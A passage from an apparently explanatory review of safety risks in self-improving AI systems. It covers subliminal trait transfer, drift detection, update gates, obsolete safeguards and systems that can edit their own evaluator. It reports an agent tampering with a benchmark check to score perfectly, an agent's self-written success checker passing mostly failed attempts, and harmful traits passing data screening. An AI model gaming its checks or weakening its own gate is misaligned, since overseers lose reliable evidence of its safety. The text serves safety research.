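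Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. The wolf results depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When they tested the student behind the 50.4 percent result with no system prompt, it named wolves only 12.9 percent of the time. The effect also depended on the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. This route may therefore matter less at frontier companies, which train whole networks. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish details of how that service trains models.

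The student may also pick up traits that the teacher was never told to have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often makes related traits more likely. A developer who tests the student only for faults known in the teacher could miss a related one.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that harmful training data can pass safety screening even when it isn't a list of numbers. Inspecting the data is still worthwhile, but developers also have to test the model trained on it.

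### Attempts to limit drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect drift while a model was still improving. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning (38 percent of the index), statistical distribution (29 percent), structure (21 percent) and vocabulary (12 percent) of a model's output. After a trial on 18 tasks, they set an alarm threshold of 0.44. They then ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 improvement cycles per task. A run stopped if the index passed the threshold, if the output broke all its constraints, or if the risk of losing earlier gains became too high.

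Quality rose by 18.3 percent in programming, 16.8 percent in mathematics and 3.8 percent in truthfulness, while the average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The model broke no constraints in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, usually by making things up. Constraints that a program can check, such as valid code syntax, held much better than a constraint against making things up. If the same is true of larger systems, safeguards that are easy to measure will be the easiest to pass on.

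The low drift is weaker evidence than it looks. Each run stopped when it passed the threshold, which helped keep the average low. The main results include no comparison with runs that had no safeguards, so they can't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. Each task had its own series of cycles, which is closer to revising an answer many times than to building a line of successors. Sahoo and colleagues also report two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

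Research on robots offers a more direct comparison of runs with and without a gate. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which one AI agent repeatedly revised the software around another agent that controlled a simulated robot. When the system accepted every revision, the robot got worse within a few rounds. When it accepted only revisions that beat the current version, success on unseen tasks rose from 51 to 67 percent. A gate can also be too strict. In a synthetic test, a conservative gate accepted none of the proposed updates and a less strict one accepted 31.6 percent. In separate runs of that test, a system that adopted every update learned better than either gated version.

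These gates measured success at a task. A safety gate has a further problem, because a higher average can hide the loss of something the previous version did well. For example, if an update makes a robot better at lifting ten kinds of object but makes it drop glass, its average score will improve even though it has become more dangerous. Luo and colleagues recommend checking each task separately as well as the total.

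Repairing a fault is harder to study than keeping it out, because the fault may have spread before anyone finds it. Once an agent's unsafe shortcut has become a reusable skill and entered a successor's training data, deleting the original memory removes neither the skill nor what the successor has learned. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing such skills and successors, or on whether a fault returns when a repaired agent resumes adapting. Most of the work they reviewed concerns keeping bad material out or limiting its immediate effects.

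Gong and colleagues propose an experiment that could fill part of this gap. Researchers would introduce a known fault, let the system go through more updates, and then remove the source of the fault while keeping everything the system had learned since. They would measure the remaining risk and repair the system. Because passing a safety test immediately after the repair would not be enough, they would then let the system adapt again to see whether the fault came back.

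### Safeguards that an update makes obsolete

An update to a system can make a safeguard fail even if the safeguard itself doesn't change. Suppose a robot arm accepts movement commands between 0 and 1, and a guard blocks anything above 0.5. An update then doubles the movement each number produces. The guard still blocks every command above 0.5, but the arm can now move twice as far as the engineers meant to allow. Luo and colleagues point out that updating the scale of a robot's actions can create this kind of problem.

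Other updates undermine safeguards in less obvious ways. A robot that practises by itself needs a routine for returning to a safe starting position. If an update changes how the robot moves, the old routine may leave it somewhere unsafe. A monitor that learned to recognise the failures of one controller may miss those of the next. Updates can also interact, so two that were safe when developers tested them separately may be unsafe together.

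The problem gets worse when an update changes the process that produces later updates. Gong and colleagues explain that tests designed for the original updating procedure may not cover the changes proposed by its replacement. For instance, developers may have designed their tests for an agent that could edit only its prompts and tools. If the agent later starts retraining its model too, passing those tests provides little information about the new weights. Unlike the Löbian obstacle, this problem can arise even when nobody is trying to prove anything about a successor.

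A developer can deal with many of these cases by keeping better records. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which checks were run on which versions of each component, and treating a check as out of date when a component it depends on changes. In the robot arm example, changing the scale would then require a new test of the guard. This works only for dependencies that somebody has recognised, and a large neural network has few clearly separate components. After a new training run, it would be safest to assume that every check on the old model is out of date.

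Going back to an earlier version doesn't always restore safety. An old controller may not work with a newer memory format or a newer guard, so developers have to save and restore compatible components together. Restoring old software also can't undo physical damage, such as an object the robot has already crushed.

Monitoring during operation can catch some of what testing misses, but it needs the same maintenance. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage. A company that changes its models and tools every few weeks would have to repeat such reviews regularly.

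### Systems that could change their own gate

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest real examples of a program that rewrites itself. A simple coding agent and its descendants edited their own code for 80 rounds, while the language model inside them stayed the same. Any new agent that could still edit code joined an archive, from which the system chose the parents of later agents. The best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. In a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score by tampering with a check instead of solving the problem.

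The agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents, and people had chosen the benchmarks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents more freedom by letting them edit the procedure that proposes improvements. Some of the resulting procedures were useful in a different field. For example, agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were better at producing new agents to grade mathematics. But people still fixed the evaluation and, in the main experiments, how the system chose parents.

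These results therefore show that a system can change its own improver and make progress under a gate that people control. They are much weaker evidence about a system that can also change the gate. A simulated robot study that Luo and colleagues describe suggests what could go wrong. In one run, an AI agent saved its own program for deciding whether the robot had succeeded. The program declared 699 later attempts successful, but 91 percent of them had failed. That run ended with a true success rate of 4.6 percent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent. This is only one run, and the agent may just have written a bad program, but it shows how an error in a system's own standard of success can affect what the system learns afterward.

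The calculation for 50 versions also changes if updates can damage the test. Suppose the test detects a missing safeguard 90 percent of the time, but each update has a 1 percent chance of disabling the test for good. The chance that a version has the safeguard then falls steadily:

| Version | Test that updates cannot change | Test that an update can disable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 73% |
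| 500 | 99.9% | 4% |

A test can keep correcting the system indefinitely if it is fixed, but it needs its own protection if the system can change it. The example also assumes that the test fails only by accident. If a weaker test lets more high-scoring updates through, selection may favour updates that weaken the test, and the decline could be faster.

Gong and colleagues therefore recommend that any change to the evaluator or the updating procedure require approval from an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. The experiments so far support this advice mainly by showing what happens when the measure of success is wrong or incomplete. Most of them used models much smaller than frontier models, although Shao and colleagues also tested some leading commercial models. Small models are easier to inspect and less useful for finding ways around a check, so good results with them may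 not carry over to frontier models. The failures may not carry over either, because a frontier developer would normally run many more safety tests.

A more informative experiment would start with two identical systems and let only one edit its gate. Researchers would score every version of both systems on a hidden set of safety tests kept outside them. If the two lines stayed equally safe over hundreds of updates, developers would have some reason to let a system help maintain its own gate. If the line with the editable gate became less safe while its own scores kept rising, they would know that the gate had stopped working and could check the saved versions to find when.
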